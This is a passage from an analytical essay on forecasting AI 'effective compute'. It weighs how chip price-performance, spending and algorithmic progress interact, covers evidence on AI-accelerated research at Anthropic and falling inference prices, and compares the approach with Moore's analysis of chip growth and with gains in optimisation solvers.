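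Better models also bring in money for chips. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8× in 2026. This revenue growth makes rapid growth in spending easier to sustain for now.

Saturation could still reverse the effect, as it did for ordinary computing. The Epoch AI author thinks AI could avoid this by replacing human workers, because companies would then be willing to spend on compute what they now spend on wages. Wages are about 60% of US output, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware. But at 2.5× a year, spending would grow a hundred-fold in five years.

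### Experiments need compute too

Researchers find better algorithms partly by training trial models, so a company that buys more chips can also test more ideas. Some ideas need large tests. In the February essay for Epoch AI, Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Others work only at large scale. Ho thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

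Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the speed of algorithmic progress:

speed of progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research compute makes progress 1.37 times as fast, doubling labour makes it 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. The formula implies that a laboratory can always make up for a shortage of chips with enough extra researchers, which may be too optimistic. If every idea needs a large training run, extra researchers would just have to wait for time on the cluster.

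*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to estimate how far researchers can replace chips, using data on staff and compute at four AI companies. The two inputs are substitutes in the basic model, but complements in a version that accounts for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest models. The result depends on which version is used, and the data are too sparse to show which is right.

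Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that compute is a severe bottleneck. Barnett estimated how much computation went into developing 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. But this figure counts every innovation equally, regardless of how much it helped, and includes only ideas that succeeded. A researcher limited to eight chips might have found the same ideas but been unable to tell which would still work in a training run thousands of times larger.

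Companies also learn from one another and from universities, so a company that stops buying chips can still benefit from experiments elsewhere. It would lose much of that benefit if the whole industry stopped buying them.

### Prices under heavy demand

Rapid growth in spending can also lower the price-performance factor, because chip makers charge more when buyers compete for a limited supply. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and still paid $26,000 in 2025. By then Nvidia was selling the GB300, which offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar, so an H100 would have had to cost about $11,000 to match it.

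The quarterly figures behind the estimate of 49% a year fit this explanation. Spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $27 billion in the second quarter of 2024, or 4.8× a year, while price-performance was nearly flat. Over the next year and a half, spending growth slowed to 1.7× a year and price-performance roughly doubled each year. This is only suggestive, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips also arrived in the second period.

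If high demand does hold price-performance down, falling chip prices would partly offset a slowdown in spending. If weak demand forced chip makers to cut prices by a fifth, each dollar would buy 1.25 times as much computation. Spread over five years, this one-time gain would add less than 5% a year. Over a longer period, weak demand could slow hardware progress, because chip makers fund new designs from sales of current chips.

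### Chips and algorithms designed for each other

Hardware and algorithms depend on each other more directly. The transformer replaced the LSTM partly because it processes all the words of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. An LSTM has to process the words in order, which would leave much of such a chip idle. Chip designers have since added circuits for the arithmetic that transformers use most.

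Hardware and algorithms each influence which improvements succeed in the other. For example, a new model design that needs fewer operations can still lose to the transformer if existing chips run it poorly.

When a gain requires both a new chip and a new method, the whole gain is lost if work on either one stops. For example, a forecaster who credits hardware with the whole doubling from 8-bit numbers would wrongly expect such gains to continue without work on algorithms.

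### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so the algorithmic factor depends on the models it helps to produce. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the speedup were close to 1.3 or 3 times.

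Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. Their main measure was the company's own version of the index that Epoch AI uses to combine benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

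If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, then doubling the index's speed means squaring effective compute's yearly growth factor, for example from 10 to 100. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

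Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to be helping the researchers for effective compute to grow twice as fast. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Part of that growth comes from training compute, which did not speed up, so algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. With the factors in the DeepMind calculation, it would be 3.2 times, or 34× a year instead of 3×.

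Research labour has to speed up more than algorithmic progress, because AI doesn't supply additional chips for experiments. If labour and research compute matter equally, making algorithmic progress three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that the required speed-up is 4 to 9 times at the start and perhaps 10 times after several months, since the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up. That is encouragingly close to Cotra's estimate, but the staff can only guess what they would have achieved without AI.

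Tadepalli objects that this leaves out how a company would react, because one whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas will want more chips to test them on. In the formula above, tripling the rate of progress takes 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays fixed. If research compute rises in step with labour, tripling both is enough, and the extra chips account for 45% of the acceleration in logarithmic terms. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can give more chips to experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster.

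The difference is partly a matter of accounting, since the company may have bought those chips only because AI made its researchers more productive. But it matters for a forecast, because most of the acceleration could continue under METR's division if research compute stopped growing, while much of it could not under Tadepalli's.

Outsiders can't check either division because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. The public numbers also depend on METR's choices. The acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it is 1.4×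 when models from all developers are included. This lower figure could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

A small experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked participants to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They assigned the models at random, so differences in skill between participants should even out. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8×. However, this was a pilot on a single task, and the task suits AI well because the effect of each change can be measured immediately.

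The same change may be happening at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. Whether this loop could sustain itself without more hardware depends on what economists call the returns to research. The loop accelerates if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, and fades out if efficiency less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Ho argues that most of them understate the returns because they assume too low a rate of algorithmic progress. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from running old inventions at larger scale, which overstates the returns. Ho ended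 up thinking a self-sustaining loop less likely than before.

Phil Trammell raises a different obstacle in a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI. A company with millions of automated researchers still has to divide the work among them and combine the results, and some experiments can't start until others finish.

### If spending stopped growing

How much the links matter can be worked out for a simple case in which spending stays flat and price-performance keeps improving 1.5× a year. Growth in physical compute then falls from 3.75× to 1.5×, which in logarithms is 31% of its former rate. Let s be the share of the algorithmic gain, also in logarithms, that depends on compute growth. If that share slows in proportion to compute and the rest continues unchanged,

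new algorithmic growth = 3^(1 − s + 0.31 × s)

| Share that depends on compute growth | Algorithmic growth a year | Effective compute a year | Total over 10 years | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 4.5× | 3.4 million× | 6.1 |
| 50% | 2.05× | 3.1× | 76,000× | 8.2 |
| 88% | 1.54× | 2.3× | 4,200× | 11.0 |
| All | 1.40× | 2.1× | 1,700× | 12.4 |

A forecaster who treats the three factors as independent overstates ten years of growth in effective compute 45-fold if half of the algorithmic gain depends on compute, and about 800-fold if 88% does. Davidson estimated that the gap between partial and full automation of cognitive work was a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute. That rise takes 8 years in the first case and 11 in the second, instead of the 6 years the forecaster would predict.

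The calculation assumes that algorithms respond immediately and in proportion, that weak demand doesn't change chip prices, and that AI doesn't take over more of the research. The 88% is the share of one historical gain that came from two inventions whose benefits grow with scale. Using it here attributes that whole gain to compute growth, which is close to a worst case. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers and LSTMs suggest a smaller number. The ratio of those exponents is 1.39, so compute growth of 3.75× a year raises the transformer's advantage by 3.75^0.39, or 1.67×, a year, which is 47% of a 3× gain in logarithmic terms.

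That covers only gains from running an existing method at larger scale. The formula for research speed gives a separate estimate for the compute used in experiments. In a common economic model, ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires steadily growing research inputs. If research compute has grown 3.75× a year and research staff 1.5×, and their logarithms are weighted by 0.45 and 0.55 respectively, compute accounts for 73% of the growth in research input. If staff doubled every year, compute's share would be 61%. Both effects may operate together, so the 50% row is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

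The slowdown would also be gradual, because a company that stops increasing its budget keeps the chips it already has. If it had bought 3.75 times as much computation each year for several years, and then held its annual spending on new chips constant, its installed capacity would grow about 2.1× in the first year, 1.8× in the second and 1.7× in the third, with growth eventually approaching 1.5× a year. These figures ignore chips that wear out. Effective compute might therefore grow faster for a few years than the table implies.

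Some published forecasts already assume that algorithmic progress depends strongly on compute growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast for the coming decade works out at 2.5× a year for training compute and 2× for algorithms, both a little over 60% of the recent rates in logarithmic terms. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute growth, a forecaster would get almost the same figure for algorithms.

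In their 2025 forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model how investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress. They conclude that the logarithm of the task length an AI system can complete grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If spending stayed flat, an increase in task length that used to take one year would take a little over three.

The effect is similar when compute growth slows without spending stopping completely. If growth in training compute falls from 4.5× a year to 1.55×, effective compute grows 4.7× a year if the factors are independent, 3.2× if half of the algorithmic gain depends on compute, and 2.3× if 88% does.

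AI-driven research could offset slower growth in spending. To make up fully for flat spending, algorithms would have to improve 7.5× a year instead of 3×, which is 1.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. That is less than the 2.5- to 3-fold acceleration that Cotra infers at Anthropic. So if that acceleration is real and could continue on slowly growing hardware, effective compute could still grow ten-fold a year. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply would have to divide it between running them, testing their ideas and training the next model.

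### Progress without larger training runs

Recent progress is the best evidence against strong dependence on training compute. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Capabilities also improved across the industry during the year when training compute hardly grew.

Progress even seems to have sped up. Epoch AI finds that it accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception is an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused recent training on such conditions, so some of the acceleration on other tests may reflect what they chose to train for.

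This evidence counts against the link between algorithms and the size of training runs, but it bears much less on the link between algorithms and experiments. The power drawn by the data centres that OpenAI rents roughly tripled during 2025, and chips that weren't training its largest model could still test ideas or generate practice problems. Developers also began using more compute for inference at about the same time. Since nobody had a flat supply of chips, it would be risky to conclude that progress could have continued with one.

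The historical record is unlikely to settle the question because budgets, staff and algorithms all grew together. Whitfill's objection about how companies choose their compute also applies here. Ho suggests studying what happens to algorithmic progress when researchers are short of compute. One way to do this would be to give similar teams randomly chosen compute budgets, let them work on the same problem for several months, and then test their best methods at a much larger scale. If teams with ten times the compute found only slightly larger gains, a slowdown in spending would do little to slow algorithmic progress.

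An extension of METR's pilot could vary cluster size as well as the AI model. Some participants would get the newer model, some a larger cluster, some both and some neither. If the newer model helped just as much on the small cluster, AI labour could replace experiments. If it helped only people with the larger cluster, faster research would still depend on spending.

Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how the company allocates its compute. A few years of such figures from several companies would show whether research compute rises with AI's share of the work, as Tadepalli expects. They would show what happens when research compute stops rising only if at least one of the companies ran short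 of chips.

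## What does a ten-fold rise in effective compute buy?

A company whose effective compute has grown ten-fold can train a model that would have taken ten times as much compute with its old methods. It could instead run ten times as many copies of a model it already has, or do a familiar task for less money. Most investors hope for a model that can do new things. Forecasters use the same phrase for all of these outcomes, but each depends on different factors.

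| What grows | Spending that counts | Efficiency that counts |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training run | The cost of that run | Compute needed to train a frontier model |
| Copies of today's model running at once | All chips used for inference | Compute needed to run a model as good as today's |
| Work per dollar on a fixed task | None | Compute needed to run a model as good as today's |
| Capability | Depends on what the company does with its compute | The same, plus the extra capability that more compute brings |

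The price-performance of chips matters in every row.

### Cheaper training and cheaper answers

Training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, but producing one token with the finished model takes about 2N, however much text it was trained on. So if a new method reaches the same quality with a third of the text and a model of the same size, training takes a third as many operations, but each answer takes as many as before. Rounding a finished model's weights to shorter numbers makes it cheaper to run but doesn't change the cost of training. Some methods raise the cost of training to make the model cheaper to run, such as training a small model for longer than usual.

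Larger training runs also tend to produce models that need more compute to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of the compute used to train it. With ten times the training compute, each token then takes about 3.2 times as much compute to generate. If the company also has ten times as many chips for inference, it can run ten times as many copies of its old model as before, but only about 3.2 times as many copies of the new one.

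Estimated halving times for training and inference compute happen to be similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares a halving time of eight months for training with one of seven and a half months for inference. But the two could diverge, so a forecaster who needs the inference figure shouldn't use the training figure instead.

### Ten billion copies and the $1,000 workload

Genewein and colleagues draw two conclusions from their growth rates. The first is that for every AI instance the world can run today, it could run more instances than there are people after ten more years of ten-fold annual growth. The arithmetic is right, since ten years of such growth gives a factor of 10 billion and the world has about 8.3 billion people. But the margin is narrow, and growth of 9.8× a year would fall short.

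This claim uses all three factors, and the algorithmic one comes mostly from studies of training. *The Price of Progress* gives a separate figure for inference, also about 3× a year. Substituting it for the training figure leaves the product unchanged, so the claim still holds, but only because the two figures happen to match.

The second claim leaves out spending. Chips improve 1.5× a year and inference algorithms 3×, for a combined 4.5×, which the report rounds down to 4×. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost $244,000 after six years, $15,300 after eight and $954 after ten, matching the report's rounded figures. At 4.5×, the ten-year cost would be $294.

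The two claims are the same calculation with and without spending growth, since 4 × 2.5 = 10. Over ten years, cheaper computation increases the number of copies a million-fold, and bigger budgets multiply that by about 9,500. If spending grew 2.5× a year for five years and then stopped growing, the total would be 100 million copies for each present one instead of 10 billion, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

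Genewein and colleagues ask readers to imagine a world in which anyone could, for a few dollars, launch AI runs like those behind a recent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. At 4× growth a year, $5 in ten years would buy what about $5 million buys now. That seems a reasonable reading of the trend for tasks whose difficulty stays fixed. They add that much useful work may need larger models, especially where people compete. For example, cheaper AI for cyber-defence also means cheaper AI for attackers, so both sides may use far more of it. Companies may also use the new compute for research instead of serving models.

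The number of copies soon stops mattering much. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the current buildout of computing capacity could support more AI agents than the US has workers. If today's chips could run even ten million agents, a ten-billion-fold increase would provide 12 million agents for every person on Earth. Long before then, the limit would be finding useful work for more copies of a 2026 model.

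### How fast does the price of a fixed task fall?

The 3× a year for inference comes from prices. Gundlach and colleagues collected the lowest price for each model's tokens between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used to complete a benchmark. They then fitted this equation to the models that offered the best combinations of score and price:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

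The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed level of performance. On difficult science and mathematics questions, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The rate looked similar on a programming benchmark, but the estimate, based on 19 models, was much less certain. When all models were included, even those that were poor value, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two.

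To separate the causes, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies selling access to the same open-weight model compete on price, so they can't charge much more than the chips cost. The researchers attributed the difference between closed and open models to competition, then divided the open-model trend by the improvement in hardware. This left about 3× a year, which they credited to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation. If the total is 5× to 10× a year, competition and hardware together account for the remaining factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

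Because this is a residual, it would also include any margin cuts by providers of open models, and better software for serving many customers at once. The estimate covers only 19 months, which is a short period on which to base a ten-year projection.

Estimates from other price studies vary widely. Epoch AI's older *AI inference price trends* found that prices fell 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level of performance. It measured the price per token, which doesn't account for newer models often using many more tokens to answer the same question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) instead measures the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, and finds that it has fallen 13× a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning model, released by OpenAI in January 2025, that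 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

The decline in cost slows over time, which matters a great deal for the $1 billion workload. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If the workload followed this path and the decline then held at 4.7× a year, it would cost about $20 after ten years. If the decline instead kept slowing at the same pace, with the logarithmic rate falling by nearly two thirds every two years, the cost would level off at around $240,000. The $1,000 estimate is between these, and nobody has ten years of data to choose among the three.

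Most buyers have seen smaller savings. Both Roodman's estimate and the 5× to 10× describe a customer who switches to each cheaper option as soon as it appears. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to build a price index like those economists use for consumer goods. Quality-adjusted prices fell about 2.1× a year. Following the price of each existing model, as statistical agencies do for software, gives only 1.1×, because it misses the gain from replacing an old model with a better one. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

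Zhu also found that these rates depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models but moved the yearly rate by two thirds of the estimated decline.

Price is also an imperfect guide to compute. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article points out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may have subsidized part of the price drop. Another says that real work also involves retries, checking and human approval, and expects the cost of a completed, checkable task to fall much more slowly than 13× a year.

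Hardware measures need the same care. Epoch AI's yearly growth figures are 4.6× for the capacity to run agents and 2.6× for 8-bit operations. Both describe the same stock of chips, but only the first accounts for memory and communication. Combined with algorithmic gains of 3× a year, the lower rate would give 830 million copies after ten years for each one that can run today, and the higher rate would give 250 billion. A single year's growth can't justify either projection, but the 300-fold gap between them comes entirely from the choice of hardware measure.

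Multiplying 4.6× by 3× could also count some hardware gains twice. Suppose a new chip moves data twice as fast but does no more arithmetic. Models become cheaper to run and their prices fall, but operations per dollar don't change. A researcher who divides the fall in price by the growth in operations per dollar will attribute the gain to algorithms. A forecaster who then multiplies by a hardware index that includes memory counts the same gain again.

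### Catching up and moving ahead

All these prices measure catch-up progress, the falling cost of doing what some model can already do. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given amount of compute. It is much harder to measure because the comparison depends on hypothetical training runs with last year's methods.

Catch-up progress can be faster because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have read how someone else reached it, and can train on the leading model's answers. None of this helps a company whose model is already the best. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

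The DeepMind report's claims about copies and costs hold ability fixed at today's level, so they depend on a catch-up rate, while a forecast of how good the best model will be depends on a frontier rate. The estimates of 16× a year and more described earlier are for catch-up in training. A forecaster who used 16× for the frontier when the right figure was 3× would overstate effective compute about 150-fold after three years.

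The price of a fixed score fell 5× to 10× a year, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, scores improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a similar pattern in list prices, where the price of tokens from the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years while flagship prices show almost no trend.

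The philosopher Toby Ord argues that dependence on longer reasoning will add a lasting cost to every use of AI. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that Ord's analysis covers only models that were the best available when they came out, so it leaves out how much cheaper the same ability later becomes. Both points can be true, since a hospital that wants today's level of diagnosis can wait for the price to drop, while a company defending its network against attackers who use the newest models will have to keep paying frontier prices.

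### Capability doesn't rise in proportion

Scaling laws show strongly diminishing returns to compute. With the exponent of 0.093 from the small transformer experiments described earlier, a ten-fold rise in effective compute reduces a model's prediction error by 19%. Even a ten-billion-fold rise would reduce it only 8.5-fold, if the law held that far. But small reductions in error can bring large gains in useful skill. Aschenbrenner measured a rise of about five orders of magnitude, half as many as in a ten-billion-fold rise, between GPT-2, which wrote shaky paragraphs, and GPT-4, which could pass professional exams. Genewein and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

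Extra copies may not make up for missing ability. In the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

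Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks. Capability, written α, is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much of that work each unit of compute can do. Tadepalli defines effective compute as efficiency multiplied by a fixed stock of chips, and measures it by the number of human researchers it would match on those tasks. This differs from the effective compute in the ten-fold calculation because it covers only inference.

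The tasks complement one another, so a large supply of one kind of work only partly compensates for a shortage of another. If AI labour were unlimited, research could still proceed no faster than

maximum research capacity = human researchers × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures how easily one research task can stand in for another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the maximum is 5.9 times what the human researchers could do alone. If tasks could not stand in for one another at all (σ = 0), it would be only twice as much, because people would simply move to the half that AI can't do.

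The table applies Tadepalli's full formula. Each entry is total research capacity as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10× the human staff | 100× | 1,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3× | 5.5× | 5.8× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 11× | 68× | 207× | 366× |
| 99% | 11× | 101× | 959× | 134,000× |

When AI can do half of research tasks, a ten-fold rise in effective compute, which takes AI labour from 10 to 100 times the human staff, increases research capacity by only 27%. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same rise increases capacity more than six-fold. But if AI labour stays at ten times the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds no capacity, because the same chips have to cover more kinds of work.

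AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses each as a return on research that must exceed 1. The return on efficiency is the logarithmic growth rate of inference efficiency divided by that of research staff, which gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. The 0.92 is equivalent to 2.5× a year and combines the estimate from *The Price of Progress* with three estimates from training.

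Nobody has a list of all research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then removes the part due to growth in compute, which gives a return on capability of 3.45.

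Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, with the lower of the two returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen. The calculation also leaves out shortages of chips for experiments or training, and assumes that METR's tasks resemble AI research in general. Its more useful result is that uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. However, the main evidence on inference efficiency is 19 months of prices.

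A new paradigm, meaning a different way of building AI, would make growth in effective compute depend on which method is used to measure it. Suppose that doubling compute under the new paradigm improves a model as much as a thousand-fold increase did under the old one. A company that quadruples its compute in a year then gets two such improvements, so its effective compute grows a million-fold in units of the old method but four-fold in units of the new one. A forecaster who tracked only the four-fold figure would think the year was ordinary, even though models had improved faster than ever before.

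If the new systems could do something that the old method couldn't do with any amount of compute, their advantage would have no finite value in the old units. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether more compute can always substitute for better models and algorithms. If it can't, some future advances won't be measurable as effective compute, however carefully researchers measure the three factors.

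## Has any field outside AI been measured the same way?

Engineers in other fields have also split a technology's progress into factors and multiplied them, but nearly all of them left out spending. The best-documented early example is Gordon Moore's analysis of computer chips. The exception comes from cryptography, where two researchers used hardware, spending and algorithmic gains, the same three factors behind the ten-fold figure, to work out how long encryption keys should be.

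### Moore's three factors

In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, saw that the number of components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on the most complex chips was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) asked where the growth had come from. He started from a single transistor in 1959, and sixteen annual doublings from there give about a 65,000-fold increase.

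Some of the growth came from larger chips. A single defect can ruin a chip, so manufacturers could make large ones economically only after they reduced defects. By 1975 the largest chips had about 20 times the area of the 1959 transistor.

Manufacturers had also learned to draw finer lines, going from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Halving the width and spacing of the lines fits four times as many components into the same area. Moore fitted a trend to the data and found that finer lines had raised density 32-fold.

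Together these account for a 20 × 32 = 640-fold rise, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited the remainder to "circuit and device cleverness". Wiring and the gaps that isolated components from each other had taken up much of the surface of early chips, and designers had found ways to fill that space.

| Factor | Gain over 16 years | Gain a year | Share (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
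| Larger chips | 20× | 1.21× | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32× | 1.24× | 31% |
| Cleverness | about 100× | 1.33× | 42% |
| Product | 64,000× | 2.0× | 100% |

Moore measured the first two factors and got the third, cleverness, by division, so any error in the total ends up in the cleverness factor. The total of 65,000 is a point on the trend line. The actual chip at the end of the line, a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, had about 32,000 components by Moore's count. Dividing that by 640, the product of the first two factors, leaves a factor of only 50 for cleverness, or 1.28× a year.

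### How the cleverness ran out

Moore then considered how long each factor could keep growing. He saw no fundamental obstacle to larger chips, and expected finer lines to contribute at least as much again as they had so far. But he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness, because the working parts of a CCD already sat side by side with almost no wasted space. He therefore forecast that by the end of the 1970s the number of components would double every two years instead of every year.

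Twenty years later, Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, compared this forecast with what had happened. The slowdown had come immediately. He had expected it to start about five years later because he knew Intel was developing denser CCD memories, which would have kept the old trend going. But engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's packaging could erase stored data, and CCDs were especially vulnerable, so the new memories never went on sale.

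Of the other two factors, density from finer lines stayed almost exactly on its old trend until 1995, and chip area grew only slightly more slowly than before. Multiplying their earlier rates gives 1.21 × 1.24 = 1.5× a year, and Moore concluded that he should have forecast this rate.

The 64-megabit memory chip that Moore expected in 1995 stores about 67 million bits, with at least one transistor per bit. That is about 2,000 times the 32,000 components of 1975, or growth of 1.46× a year.

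| Forecast made from the chip of 1975 | Growth by 1995 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1,000,000× |
| Doubling every year until 1980, then every two years | 5,800× |
| Larger chips and finer lines only | 3,200× |
| Actual growth | about 2,000× |

Moore predicted the slowdown because he had asked how much longer each factor could grow. A forecaster who knew only the total would have had no reason to expect it, and after twenty years their forecast would have been about 500 times too high.

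This is the best argument for splitting up the AI figure too. Both calculations combine relatively well-measured hardware trends with a less certain factor for better methods, which is the largest of the three factors in each. Cleverness accounted for 42% of the growth in chip complexity, and algorithms account for 45% of the growth in the DeepMind calculation.

Moore could see the limit on gains from clever chip design, because they end once a chip has no unused space. Some AI gains, such as those from better chip utilisation, have a similar limit. Reaching a given test score presumably also requires some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows what it is, so forecasters can't tell how close today's algorithms are to it.

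The totals also differ, because people can count the components on a chip with a microscope, while effective compute describes a hypothetical training run.

Chip area isn't a spending factor either, although it looks a little like one. Using twice as many chips of the same kind for the same time makes a training run cost about twice as much. But chips grew larger mainly because factories made fewer defects, and the cost of each component fell at the same time.

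In the 1995 talk, Moore presented spending as a threat to the trend. A piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years, a growth rate of about 1.27× a year. New factories already cost more than $2 billion. The industry's sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and were on course to reach 1% by about 2005. On the same trend, sales would have equalled all of world output by the middle of this century, so their growth had to slow. Moore increasingly thought that money would determine the pace of technical progress.

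Multiplying the growth in components by the growth in equipment prices would make no sense, because manufacturers bought the expensive equipment to draw finer lines, so spending was a cause of one of the factors. AI spending can also cause another factor to grow, but it buys chips for training too, which makes it a factor in its own right.

### Faster computers and better solvers

Companies use programs called solvers to plan production, schedule aircraft and route deliveries. In a linear program, the solver chooses a large set of quantities, such as how much of each product to make in each factory, to minimise cost within limits on capacity and demand. The costs and limits must all be weighted sums of these quantities. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder.

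For a single problem, a researcher can separate hardware from software with a stopwatch, by timing the old solver on both an old computer and a new one:

hardware gain = old solver on old computer ÷ old solver on new computer

software gain = old solver on new computer ÷ new solver on new computer

Multiplying the hardware speed-up by the algorithm speed-up cancels the time for the old solver on the new computer, so the product is exactly the total speed-up for any problem. *big problems with big iron* (2011), a post on a computer science blog, states that speed-up is always the product of a hardware term and an algorithm term.

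*Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US president and Congress, contains the most quoted example. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and methods of the time. By 2003 it took about a minute. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 in this 43 million-fold gain to faster processors and a factor of 43,000 to better algorithms. Over fifteen years, these gains average 1.58× a year for hardware and 2.04× for algorithms, or 3.2× together.

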